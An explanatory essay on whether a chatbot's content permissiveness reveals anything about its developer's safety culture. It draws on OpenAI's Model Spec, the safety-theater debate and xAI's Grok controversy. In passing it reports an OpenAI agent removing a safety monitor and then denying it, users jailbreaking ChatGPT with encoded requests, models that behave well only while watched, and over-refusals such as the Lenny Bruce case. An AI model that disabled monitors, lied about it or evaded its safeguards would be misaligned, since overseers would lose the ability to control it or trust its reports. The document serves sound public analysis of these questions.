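# Whether chatbot content permissiveness bears on AI safety and developer safety culture

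## How companies decide what a chatbot will say

AI chatbots differ in content permissiveness, meaning how readily they produce sexual, violent, offensive or politically contested material when an adult asks for it. One chatbot will write an explicit sex scene, a string of slurs or an opinion on abortion with little prompting, while another will decline or soften its answer. The companies that build the most capable models also face more severe risks. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or it might act in ways its developers cannot control. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether a company's choices on erotica and insults reveal anything about how it handles these severe risks, or affect the risks themselves.

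The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, gives two possible replies to an adult who asks a chatbot for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train (OpenAI, 2025). Both stories open with the same line about the tension between the characters. In one reply, the scene then becomes sexually explicit. In the other, the chatbot first says that it can't write sexually explicit content, then writes a version that is suggestive but not graphic. OpenAI marked the suggestive reply as correct and the explicit one as a violation.

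Neither version is likely to hurt anyone, so people who argue over which is better are mostly arguing about whether a company should overrule an adult's taste in fiction, and whether a company that would willingly supply the explicit scene is careless elsewhere too. They usually compare defaults, meaning what a chatbot does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. But a default results from several mechanisms, some of which have little to do with anyone's considered view of what adults should read.

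### The layers behind a refusal

Companies control what a chatbot will say mainly through training. A language model without this training will continue almost any text. Developers train it further on conversations, favoring some replies over others, until it tends to answer certain requests and refuse the rest. The model may still behave in ways they did not intend, and OpenAI gives several reasons in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026): training lags behind the written rules, can teach the wrong behavior by accident, and cannot cover every situation that users come up with. A model can also give the right answers during training for reasons that fail elsewhere. An embarrassing reply is therefore weak evidence of a permissive policy, since the company may have wanted a different one.

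After training a chatbot, the company also gives it a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users generally don't see. The prompt changes the chatbot's behavior without retraining. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of one ChatGPT model in January 2026 to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. A business that builds its own product on a model adds further instructions, so the same model can be terse at a bank's help desk and playful in a game.

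Companies also use filters, which are separate programs and often small models trained for this purpose. They scan users' messages, or the chatbot's replies before they go out, and block whatever matches a forbidden category. OpenAI treats this blocking and monitoring as outside the Model Spec, partly because the chatbot often lacks the context to judge whether someone is misusing it. Some filters are separate products. In November 2026, with *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI released a tool that detects child sexual abuse material.

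Age checks determine which set of rules applies. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. They say the chatbot should refuse certain requests, including sexualized or violent roleplay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) covers a later plan to narrow answers about weapons and security systems for users OpenAI classifies as teens, even in chats that seem harmless. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager would presumably get the narrower answers too.

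The last layer, usage policies, applies to users rather than to the software. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules or get around the safeguards may lose access. This lets the company make the chatbot more permissive than it otherwise could. For example, OpenAI wants its model to answer a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could ask the same question. It treats the thief's use as misuse by a person, to be handled through the user's account, rather than as a fault in the model.

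A user who reads "I can't help with that" rarely knows whether it came from training, a hidden instruction, a filter or a mistaken guess about the user's age. A company can loosen one of these layers while tightening another, so the same answer from two chatbots may result from different decisions.

### The Model Spec as a worked example

Developers around the world now commonly publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. OpenAI's is a convenient example because the company has dated and archived its revisions. The first version appeared in May 2024. The next major version, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) in February 2025, added an explicit commitment to intellectual freedom and a section called "Stay in bounds," which the company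 intended as a complete account of when its models should refuse. The version of 27 October 2025 expanded the guidance on mental health and emotional reliance. The latest major revision is dated 29 October 2026.

The core of the document is a ranking of instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The October 2025 version has five levels.

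| Level | What sits there | What can displace it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Nothing | No steps toward making a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI's rules that may vary by product or by the user's age | Only OpenAI, through a system message | No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | Instructions from a business that builds on the model | Root and system rules | A shop's assistant may not offer free shipping |
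| User | Requests from the person typing, and OpenAI's firmer defaults | For the defaults, an explicit request | No gratuitous insults, unless the user asks for a roast |
| Guideline | OpenAI's looser defaults | An explicit request, or just the context | No swearing, until someone wants a realistic pirate |

OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the bottom of this ranking because, it says, it wants to avoid being paternalistic. It also treats over-refusal, or declining a harmless request, as an error. For example, if a user types only "legal insider trading," the model should explain how company insiders may lawfully trade their own firm's shares, and lecturing the user about crime counts as a violation.

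A second scheme sorts content by how much context can excuse it. OpenAI uses three tiers. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, records that they were already in place in February 2025.

The prohibited tier contains only sexual content involving minors, which is off limits in every circumstance. The model should not translate or edit such material even when a user supplies it, but it may discuss the subject factually, for instance in sex education.

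Restricted content covers dangerous information and sensitive personal data. For example, the model may describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms, but it may not give a recipe with quantities and temperatures, even for a historical or educational purpose. The one exception is that the model may translate or summarize restricted text the user has pasted in, as long as it adds nothing, because the user already has the material.

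Erotica and gore fall in the sensitive content tier, where context does matter. Under the October 2025 version, the model may produce such material in scientific, historical, news or artistic settings, but not in response to a request with no such context, like the one for the train story. OpenAI set this rule at the system level, so users and businesses cannot switch it off, but OpenAI can do so for a chosen group of users without changing any root rule. In the same passage, the company said that many users had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was looking for a way to offer one while still barring sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. It announced an erotica option for adults in October 2025 and retreated from it in March 2026. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributed the reversal largely to business priorities and trouble in testing.

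Hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, is also in the sensitive tier, but OpenAI bans it at the root level. The model may still quote propaganda to explain it. Political manipulation is in the restricted tier, and OpenAI prohibits persuasion targeted at particular people or groups. The model may write a rousing speech for a candidate, but it should not write a letter that exploits one neighbor's insecurities or posts designed to stir up a particular age group.

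The levels are not quite a scale of danger. The root level includes the rule against helping with biological weapons, but also rules against reproducing copyrighted song lyrics and giving out a mayor's personal phone number. OpenAI describes root rules as guarding against catastrophic risk and physical harm, but also against breaking the law. Measuring a company's caution by counting its unbreakable rules would therefore mean adding up very different things.

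OpenAI's red-line principles, which are commitments covering all uses of its models, come closer to a list of what the company regards as grave. The models should never facilitate severe harms such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse or mass surveillance. Humanity should stay in control of how AI is used and how its behavior is shaped, and the company will protect users' privacy. The principles do not mention erotica between adults, gore or swearing.

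OpenAI's reasons for restricting sexual stories may lie partly in the three goals it states at the top of the October 2025 version: to deploy models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The third goal is brand safety, which means protecting a company from embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers, and OpenAI deserves some credit for stating it. However, OpenAI does not say which goal each rule serves. The ban on explicit stories could rest on concern about harm, bad publicity, or both, and outsiders cannot tell how much each matters.

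OpenAI's October 2026 revision regroups all this around five values. OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people choose for themselves, and acting with care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the red lines had not changed and the chain of command was essentially the same, but objected to some shifts of emphasis at the root level.

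### Rules for catastrophic risk

A separate kind of document, the catastrophic-risk policy, covers capabilities that could cause mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or escape from human control. Typically a company names the capabilities that worry it, commits to testing new models for them, and specifies which results require safeguards before release or further development. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework.

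OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework and Model Spec as complementary. It says the Preparedness Framework "focuses on risks from frontier capabilities and the safeguards required as those ..." where "frontier" refers to the most advanced models, while the Model Spec addresses how models should behave across a wide range of situations.

A content policy governs a model's replies, while a catastrophic-risk policy governs the model itself. In OpenAI's own examples of content rules, the model should simply say yes when asked whether the United States regulates Ebola as a dangerous pathogen, but refuse when asked how to grow a tiny sample of a pathogen into a usable quantity. No single reply can show how much real help the model could give a would-be attacker who got past the refusals, so companies use preparedness tests to judge that and to decide what protection the model needs.

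The two kinds of policy sometimes overlap. A refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen is an application of the Model Spec, and it is also one of the safeguards a company would rely on once its tests showed that the model could give the explanation. The policies don't overlap on the train story, because no plausible improvement in a model's erotica would make it a means of mass harm. Some of the gravest risks barely involve content. A model could disable the software monitoring it, for example, without writing anything offensive.

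### Safety culture, and what outsiders can see of it

Written policies matter only if people follow them when doing so is difficult. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency brought the term "safety culture" into use after the 1986 Chernobyl accident to describe whether the people who run a plant put safety problems ahead of the production schedule, which an equipment inspection will miss. Aviation supplied a working model of one part of safety culture when it began letting American pilots report their own errors confidentially to NASA in the 1970s, on the theory that people who expect punishment will keep near misses to themselves. In an AI company, safety culture means the habits, incentives and authority that determine whether staff look for known risks, report them and act on them.

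Outsiders see little of this process. They learn about it most regularly from published tests, especially the system card, a report that a company releases with a model to describe its safety tests and their results. Bad news in these publications is ambiguous. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The incident is evidence of weak control over the company's models, but disclosing it is also evidence that the company is willing to look for problems and report them.

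Staff departures are another piece of evidence, particularly when safety researchers leave and explain why, though people quit for many reasons and confidentiality agreements can prevent those with relevant information from speaking. It is probably more informative to know who can stop a launch and whether they have ever done so, but little of this tends to be public. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company withdrew an update to one of its models within a week in June 2025, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. The notes do not show who made that decision or whether the same person could have stopped the launch of a flagship product.

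Content permissiveness, by comparison, is easy to observe. Anyone with an account can test it in a minute and post the result, which largely explains why people treat it as a clue to what they can't see.

Observers disagree about whether a chatbot's permissiveness is a good clue to its developer's safety culture. Some consider restrictions on what adults may read paternalistic, or a distraction from graver dangers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed a similar sentiment when he said the company was not "the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). Others think lax defaults reveal weak safety habits or help to cause them, often citing Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A third view, separability, is that a company can set its content policy and its catastrophic-risk policy independently, so one is poor evidence about the other.

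## The view that content restrictions are paternalistic or a distraction

People who object to restrictive chatbots tend to make one of two arguments, and often conflate them. The autonomy argument is that adults may lawfully read and write erotica, insults and unpopular opinions, so a company whose chatbot refuses to help is substituting its judgment for theirs. The distraction argument, made largely by people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, is that keeping chatbots polite does nothing to prevent one and may hinder efforts to do so.

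The autonomy and distraction arguments need separate answers because a person can make one without accepting the other. A civil libertarian who has never thought about rogue AI can object to content restrictions on grounds of autonomy, and someone who finds erotica distasteful can still argue that restricting it is a distraction.

### The autonomy argument

Altman gave the best-known version of this view in October 2025, after announcing that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. Critics of the plan included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman compared the plan to R-rated films, where precautions for younger viewers coexist with leeway for adults, and said that giving people a lot of freedom in how they use AI was an important part of OpenAI's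 mission. In a longer extract from his post in Futurism, he said OpenAI would still not allow things that harm others and would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from everyone else.

OpenAI was using the slogan before the erotica plan. In a September 2025 statement about teenagers, it said its staff used "Treat our adult users like adults" to describe extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. For example, OpenAI said the chatbot should not flirt much by default, but it should flirt with an adult who asks. Similarly, the chatbot should not by default explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character does.

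OpenAI makes a similar case for political and cultural topics under the name of intellectual freedom. When it revised the Model Spec in February 2025, OpenAI said that no idea was inherently off limits as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. In the October 2025 version, it went further and argued that a chatbot that declines to discuss a polarizing event implicitly endorses the status quo account of it. So the model should describe the Tiananmen Square massacre when someone asks about the square's story, and it should write an argument that Stalin was a good leader if a user asks for one. On contested moral questions such as euthanasia, it should by default set out the considerations without taking a side, though it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

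These rules reflect OpenAI's worry about its own power. The company expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, and a rule that would be unremarkable in one business is more serious when it applies to everyone. OpenAI also says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI says the model should write it, and it counts opening with a list of ethical questions as a violation.

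This argument is stronger when people have fewer alternatives. A bookshop that doesn't stock erotica wrongs nobody, because customers can buy it elsewhere. In an early 2024 essay in Time, two free-speech advocates acknowledged that search engines and YouTube already offered much of what chatbots filtered out, but noted that Google and Microsoft were building the same models into search, email and word processors. They imagined a word processor that blocked people from writing about topics it classed as harmful. For now, an adult refused by one chatbot can try a rival or run a model at home, so the concern is mainly about where the market is heading.

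The essay also gives a good example of over-refusal. Its writers asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini about Lenny Bruce, the American comedian who was convicted of obscenity for his profanity and posthumously pardoned in 2003. Both chatbots praised him for challenging the norms of his day but declined to give examples of what he had said. The writers accepted that chatbots should not help with chemical or biological weapons, child abuse material or fake sexual images of real people, but they objected to a category of "harm" so vague that users could not tell where it ended or why.

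Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, if a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with a spouse, the model should answer that it is perfectly okay. If the user then asks why it won't help write some, the model should explain that company policy prohibits it. These positions are consistent only if OpenAI has a reason for refusing other than the couple's own good, such as the difficulty of keeping erotica from children or the company's reputation.

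Elon Musk's best-known complaint about a rival chatbot concerned Google's Gemini. He and other users of X, his social network, shared examples of Gemini refusing to generate images of white people, even when asked for a historical figure, and Google apologized. People on his side of the dispute thought Google was imposing its politics at the expense of accuracy. Altman's principle, which concerns what an adult can get by asking, does not address this complaint about what Google had built in without anyone asking. An adult setting would not have fixed the problem, since a chatbot can be slanted even if it refuses nothing.

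### What working age checks would settle

Critics of the erotica plan raised three concerns: minors, emotional dependence and people in crisis. Age checks deal with only one of them.

Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out "successfully enough" and predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT. If the age checks worked, this objection would fail, just as the existence of children is no argument against R-rated films. But the checks can let minors through or mistake adults for minors. OpenAI has said that it will apply its under-18 safeguards when it is unsure of someone's age, a commitment that Tech Policy Press welcomed. The autonomy argument therefore survives the objection about minors, though adults whom the system misjudges may have to give up some privacy to correct the mistake.

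Cuban also said that nobody yet knows how addictive chatbots can be or whether they might psychologically damage young adults. Age checks do not address that concern, because young adults would pass them. Some evidence suggests that attachment to chatbots is common. Vantage Point Counseling Services surveyed 1,012 American adults in September 2025, and nearly one in three reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. In describing the survey, Quiroz-Gutierrez does not report how many of those people were worse off for it.

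Defenders of autonomy can reply that adults are free to gamble and smoke. That reply is weaker for chatbots, because smokers have long been warned of the risks and, by Cuban's account, chatbot users can't be yet. OpenAI's motives also invite suspicion. In August 2025, two months before the announcement, Altman told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, and described such features as a way to boost growth at the expense of the company's long-term goal. The case for letting adults have erotica doesn't depend on the company's motives, but Altman's remarks are a reason not to leave the question of dependence to OpenAI.

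A ban on explicit writing is a poor remedy for dependence. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes an example of a bad reply to a lonely user, in which the chatbot says it wishes it could be there to hold them. That reply isn't explicit, but it could deepen an attachment more than a page of pornography would. OpenAI put its rule against undermining users' human relationships at the root level, so in principle it could lift the erotica rule for adults and keep the protection against dependence. The two may conflict in practice, because Altman also promised a version of ChatGPT that would act like a friend and seem very human-like for users who wanted it.

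The concern about people in crisis also remains, since an age check doesn't reveal a user's state of mind. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that their child had discussed methods with ChatGPT. An adult in the same state would be in similar danger. According to its release notes, OpenAI extended its self-harm guidance in October 2025 to cover signs of delusion and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs.

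Altman had already granted this exception without contradicting himself. John Stuart Mill, who thought people should generally be free to take risks with their own lives, still allowed a bystander to seize a man about to step onto a bridge he did not know was unsafe. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. It protects people whose choices are not fully informed or voluntary, and leaves everyone else alone. A chatbot company will find it hard to tell the two groups apart from text alone, because a novelist's questions about overdoses may look much like those of someone in despair.

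### The charge of safety theater

In 2022, as companies released image generators to the public, some people who worried about AI catastrophe began to complain about the content filters. The filters would flag an innocuous prompt as sensitive, then let another prompt produce a gory picture. The critics called this "safety theater", after the "hygiene theater" of the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave three arguments for the charge. Others who also worried about catastrophe disputed all three.

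Critics of content restrictions have pointed first to the record of censorship. Nearly everyone now regards Hollywood's Hays Code, which restricted American films from the 1930s to the 1960s, as a mistake, and censors used it to hold back anti-Nazi films. Automated filters also can't directly measure how hateful or violent a passage is, so they rely on proxies such as particular words. TikTok users learned to replace flagged words with soundalikes, which made their videos no cleaner but made the ones about sex education or war harder for outsiders to find and follow.

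Opponents replied that this was an argument against censorship in general, and didn't show that it was wrong to stop a chatbot from producing slurs or threats. Pranksters had already tricked a bot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, into threatening people. Opponents also argued that wrongly blocking a machine does less damage than silencing a person, and the critics more or less conceded this. The historical examples justify examining each new rule closely, but most of them involve human speakers who had something to say.

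The critics also argued that hiding bad outputs gives false assurance. If a filter blocks a model's violent replies, the model still produces them, but outsiders lose the chance to notice what is wrong with it. Developers might even end up selecting for models that only appear well behaved, a possibility researchers have since explored in experiments.

The objectors doubted that content restrictions misled anyone about safety. They argued that few people would believe an image generator was safe until they saw it draw something violent, and that researchers who study catastrophic risk already assumed filters would not contain a dangerous system. These researchers most fear an AI that gets around its restrictions, so a model that a simple filter can restrain is probably not the one to worry about. Some objectors thought content rules might even be useful practice, because getting a model to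 reliably avoid any category of output is a small version of the problem of getting AI to do what its developers intend. The critics answered that researchers could study this without imposing the resulting restrictions on customers.

Rules against erotica may also have an accidental benefit. Many people want pornography and try to get past the filters that block it, so a company quickly learns how weak those filters are. If the same techniques are used to screen questions about pathogens, this information is valuable, and it counts against the claim of false assurance, provided that someone at the company makes the connection.

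The remaining argument was that calling content restrictions "safety" may make people take AI safety less seriously. If a company refuses to generate a nude in the style of Botticelli and calls the refusal safety, a user may conclude that AI safety means prudishness and dismiss warnings about human extinction as more of it. Conservatives and libertarians who already suspect technology companies of left-wing bias may take the warnings as a pretext for censorship. People on the left object too, for instance when filters block material on sex education or gay life. There are also secondhand accounts of AI companies making a great fuss over the possibility that users could get around a minor model's restrictions, which left some staff mildly disillusioned and made safety look unserious.

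The critics supported this with only a handful of Twitter posts, none especially popular, and one objector said it was easy to find twice as many that pointed the other way. Another doubted that anyone who mattered would confuse the two kinds of safety if they understood both, disliked the content rules and sympathized with the work on preventing extinction. That may be true of experts, but the critics' argument is more plausible for voters and legislators who understand neither kind well and hear both called "safety". It would take surveys, rather than a few angry posts, to establish whether content rules reduce public support for safety advocates.

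### Brand safety and the search for another word

A joke from the same circles defines AI safety as the branch of computer science that protects the brands of AI companies. The joke has some basis, since OpenAI lists protection from reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec. It also reflects a serious worry that managers will suppress warning signs because they are embarrassing. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it obeys people only because they could switch it off. The remark is embarrassing and, in today's systems, quite possibly meaningless. Training the chatbot never to say such things protects the company's brand, but it also removes a warning that might one day be accurate.

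In the companies' defense, they were responding to journalists and the public, who had punished them for offensive outputs, most famously after Twitter users coaxed racist posts out of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Some of their chatbots' preachiness was also unintended.

A harsher version of the criticism is that some safety advocates deliberately blurred the line between catastrophic risk and bias or offensive speech because it won them allies on the left and influence inside AI companies. A more innocent explanation is that researchers can't run experiments on a real catastrophe, so they study smaller problems in its place, such as whether a model can learn to avoid insults, and describe the work in terms of the larger danger. People who have followed the companies closely also disagree about how far the same staff work on both catastrophic risk and content restrictions. Researchers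 concerned with catastrophe helped develop training on human ratings, which companies then used to make chatbots refuse erotica, but different teams seem to have done most of the detailed content work.

The easiest remedy proposed is for a company that refuses a request because it might get sued to say so, which would annoy users less than claiming to know what is good for them. Another proposal was to restrict models less visibly, by leaving sexual images out of the training data so that there is nothing to refuse. One critic objected sharply that blatant censorship would be better, because people can only trust a company whose restrictions they can see. Anyone who cares about autonomy should probably agree with the critic, since an adult who meets an open refusal can look for another product but may never notice what was left out of the training data.

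Others wanted to rename the field. Social media companies had long used "trust and safety" for removing pornography and harassment, so researchers worried about extinction were using a word that already had another meaning. Some suggestions were to stop using it for their work or to switch to "security," which sounds more prestigious and has an established research field. One objection was that security suggests protection against a malicious outsider, while safety is about preventing accidents. The reply was that advanced AI might itself be the adversary. The bluntest candidate, "notkilleveryoneism," could not be confused with content rules, but even people who liked the idea thought it sounded too ridiculous to spread.

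### Wrong, useless or damaging

Critics of content restrictions make three claims: that restrictions are wrong in themselves, that they are useless, and that they damage serious safety work. A critic can easily hold one of these without the others.

A free-speech advocate may think restrictions are wrong because they work, since a filter that anyone could get around would take little away from adults. A security engineer may think they are useless because determined users always get around them, yet see nothing wrong with them, just as few employees consider it oppressive when an office firewall blocks games and pornography. A researcher who fears catastrophe may believe that a company is entitled to refuse erotica, and that refusing does some lonely people good, but wish the company would stop calling this "safety".

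A remedy for one complaint can leave another unresolved or make it worse. An opt-in setting for adults would satisfy the free-speech advocate, but the filters would remain just as easy for everyone else to bypass. Stronger filters would address the engineer's complaint but annoy the advocate further. A new name would satisfy the researcher but would not give users access to erotica.

What outsiders can infer from a permissive chatbot also depends on which claim is true. If restrictions are wrong in themselves, a company that drops them may simply respect its customers, and could be either careful or careless about biological weapons. If restrictions are useless, neither a strict chatbot nor a lax one is evidence of a safe developer. If restrictions damage serious safety work, loosening them might help that work slightly, but this matters little unless someone at the company is doing it.

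## The view that lax defaults reveal or cause weak safety

Other people think a chatbot's behavior shows whether its developer is doing serious safety work. The signal argument is that a company releasing a product with obvious, easily avoidable harms has probably skipped harder precautions too. The common-cause argument is that a developer that can't make its chatbot follow rules about rudeness can't make it follow rules about weapons either. The norm-erosion argument is that each standard a company relaxes for profit makes the next one easier to relax. Lax content helps cause weak safety if the norm-erosion argument is right, but it is only a symptom under the other two.

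### What rival researchers said about Grok

In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler." Around the same time, xAI released a more advanced model, Grok 4, and added animated "companions," including Ani, a flirtatious anime girlfriend. Two safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticized xAI: Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. They objected mainly that xAI had not published safety documentation for Grok 4, rather than to the Hitler posts or the companions.

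Barak said he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers but called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible." In the thread, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #125*, Barak described "mechahitler" as "the smallest problem." He first objected that xAI had published no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He then said it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, because the model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Last, he objected that the companions tried to amplify the worst existing problems with emotional dependence, but he did not mention sex.

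Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Marks also focused on the missing documents, calling their absence "reckless" and asking which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Marks also pointed out that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects such as Israel and Palestine, a behavior xAI had not documented.

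One of Marks's claims went further than the public evidence allowed. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai quotes Marks as saying that other companies "at least do something, anything" to assess safety before release and write up the findings, while xAI does not. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders could not tell how good the tests were. xAI later published a risk framework and its first model card, though *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the framework would do very little to reduce risk.

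Both researchers worked for xAI's competitors, which is a reason for some suspicion. Barak said this had made him reluctant to post, but that "it's not about competition" and he didn't want Grok to fail. He also noted that every other leading developer, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published at least some evaluations with its models.

Nobody can check Barak's motives, but the charge about the system card doesn't depend on them, since anyone could confirm that there wasn't one. Competition is more likely to have affected the choice of system cards as the standard. People who work for companies that publish them will naturally see them as a mark of responsibility, though those companies have lapses of their own. Marks granted that Google and OpenAI had "issues," and Nolan notes that both had released models before the accompanying cards. But xAI had itself promised, at a summit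 in Seoul in May 2024, to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments, so the standard did not come only from its rivals.

Barak and Marks therefore relied on more direct evidence, the missing documents and the advice on chemical weapons, rather than treating Grok's offensiveness as a sign of hidden problems. The signal argument is for cases where outsiders have less direct evidence.

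### The signal argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The company released a product that caused harm it could have foreseen.
2. It could have prevented the harm cheaply.
3. It therefore failed because of its habits or priorities, and not because the problem was hard.
4. The same habits and priorities determine whether it takes precautions against severe risks, which cost more and are harder for outsiders to see.

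On this view, the company has probably skipped some of those precautions as well. Similarly, a diner who finds a filthy restroom in a restaurant infers that the kitchen is probably dirty too. The diner is probably right if the same manager is responsible for both.

Grok's lack of effective age checks is an example of a harm that satisfies the first two premises. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* found that the website did not check users' ages, while the mobile app asked for an age at signup but did not verify it. Accurate age checks are hard to build, but a developer can foresee without any research that minors will use a chatbot that lacks them.

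Software developers drew a similar inference from the Hitler posts. People first suspected a line that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Willison (2025) quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that the line explained everything, because a small change to the prompt would not push other models into racism and Nazism. Even if the line was responsible, Bicking said, its having such an effect "speaks to a much looser approach to model safety." This reasoning is sound, though limited, because one careless sentence in a prompt shouldn't be able to undo good safety training.

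However, it is easy to misjudge what a company could have foreseen. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *No, Grok, No* that people who want an outrageous screenshot can try as often as they like, and may hide instructions in their messages that other readers never see. A reply that took a thousand attempts is weak evidence of carelessness, much weaker than one that appears on the first attempt. Mowshowitz still thought that Grok's worst posts were inexcusable and that xAI should have tested its changes before releasing them.

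Erotica for adults satisfies the first premise only if one thinks that erotica is itself harmful. A company that lets adults read explicit stories shows no sign of carelessness if it checks their ages and tests whether they become dependent on the chatbot. Releasing a flattering, clingy chatbot without testing it is a sign of carelessness, even if the company bans erotica. The signal argument is therefore about precautions, and it bears on permissiveness only because permissive products usually need more of them.

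Rudeness in a chatbot seems to be stronger evidence about its developer's safety culture than politeness is. Every company that sells to schools and banks has a commercial reason to keep its chatbot polite, so politeness is weak evidence, whereas a company whose chatbot is rude may be failing at something its own reputation depends on. But some companies want a different reputation. Musk has marketed Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, and its customers may want a chatbot that swears and insults. In that case its rudeness is evidence about xAI's market, although praise for Hitler is harder to explain that way.

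The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A small safety team might reasonably ignore insults and spend its time on pathogens, and the resulting chatbot would look careless to outsiders. Whether a company approaches both problems with the same habits depends on how it organizes the work. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #125*, Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in mid-2025 after a year there, reported that more people worked on safety than outsiders might expect. They focused mostly on what French-Owen called practical risks, including hate speech, political manipulation, self-harm and biological weapons. Fewer worked on AI seeking power or rapidly improving itself. If that is typical, carelessness about hate speech may well be a sign of carelessness about biological weapons, but it is a worse guide to how a company handles loss of control.

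### The common-cause argument

Some people would find it more alarming if xAI tried hard to prevent the Hitler posts and failed than if it was careless. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, asked how developers will safely deploy far more capable systems if they can't even stop today's systems from calling themselves MechaHitler.

The writer Sarah Constantin argued that same week that either the company didn't take enough care or nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never do such a thing, and possibly both. In her view, boycotts and bad publicity can deal with a careless company, but an unsolved technical problem calls for research and for more caution about relying on AI where mistakes have serious consequences. If xAI was merely careless, she added, we can't learn anything from the episode about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers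 intend.

The signal argument depends on the developer's carelessness, while the common-cause argument depends on the unsolved problem of controlling models reliably. These explanations compete, though both can be partly true of the same episode. If no developer can reliably control its models, a rude chatbot is weak evidence that its developer is worse than others.

The common-cause argument runs as follows:

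1. The developer tried to stop its chatbot from being rude and failed.
2. It failed because its methods cannot make a chatbot reliably follow any rule.
3. It relies on the same methods to enforce its rules about weapons.

On this view, a chatbot is rude because its developer lacks control over it, and the same lack of control makes its rules about weapons unreliable, even if nobody has broken them yet. The rudeness doesn't cause the weapons problem, and a rude chatbot need not be dangerous in itself.

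People found evidence for the second premise in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had worked hard to stop it from making racist remarks, mainly by training it on human ratings. Users got around this training in ways that would never work on a human. For example, ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the user encoded the request as a jumble of letters and numbers. The nonprofit Redwood Research had similar trouble training a story-writing model to avoid violence. It had to find and penalize about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts still produced violent scenes.

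Some people who worried about AI catastrophe argued that racist chatbot outputs showed that a leading company's best methods had failed to make its product follow a rule, which mattered whether one found the outputs appalling or the effort to prevent them ridiculous. OpenAI could keep training against each trick as users discovered it, and might eventually reach the usual standard of computer security, where only a few experts can break in. That would be good enough for a chatbot, but not for a system in which a single failure was disastrous, or for one clever enough to behave well only while its developers were watching. They concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by AI should be allies, since neither group will get what it wants until developers can control their models.

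The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk that AI will cause human extinction, makes a more general version of this case in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. The paper cites a 2023 statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had no solution for controlling an AI much smarter than people, because current training relies on human supervision and people would no longer be able to supervise such an AI.

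But ChatGPT's early users exploited a different weakness. Anyone can tell when a chatbot is being racist, so supervision was easy in 2022, and OpenAI's difficulty was covering every situation. With a superhuman system, people might not be able to recognize a dangerous answer. Failure to prevent rudeness, the easier problem, is a bad sign, but a developer could solve it completely and still be unable to control a more advanced model.

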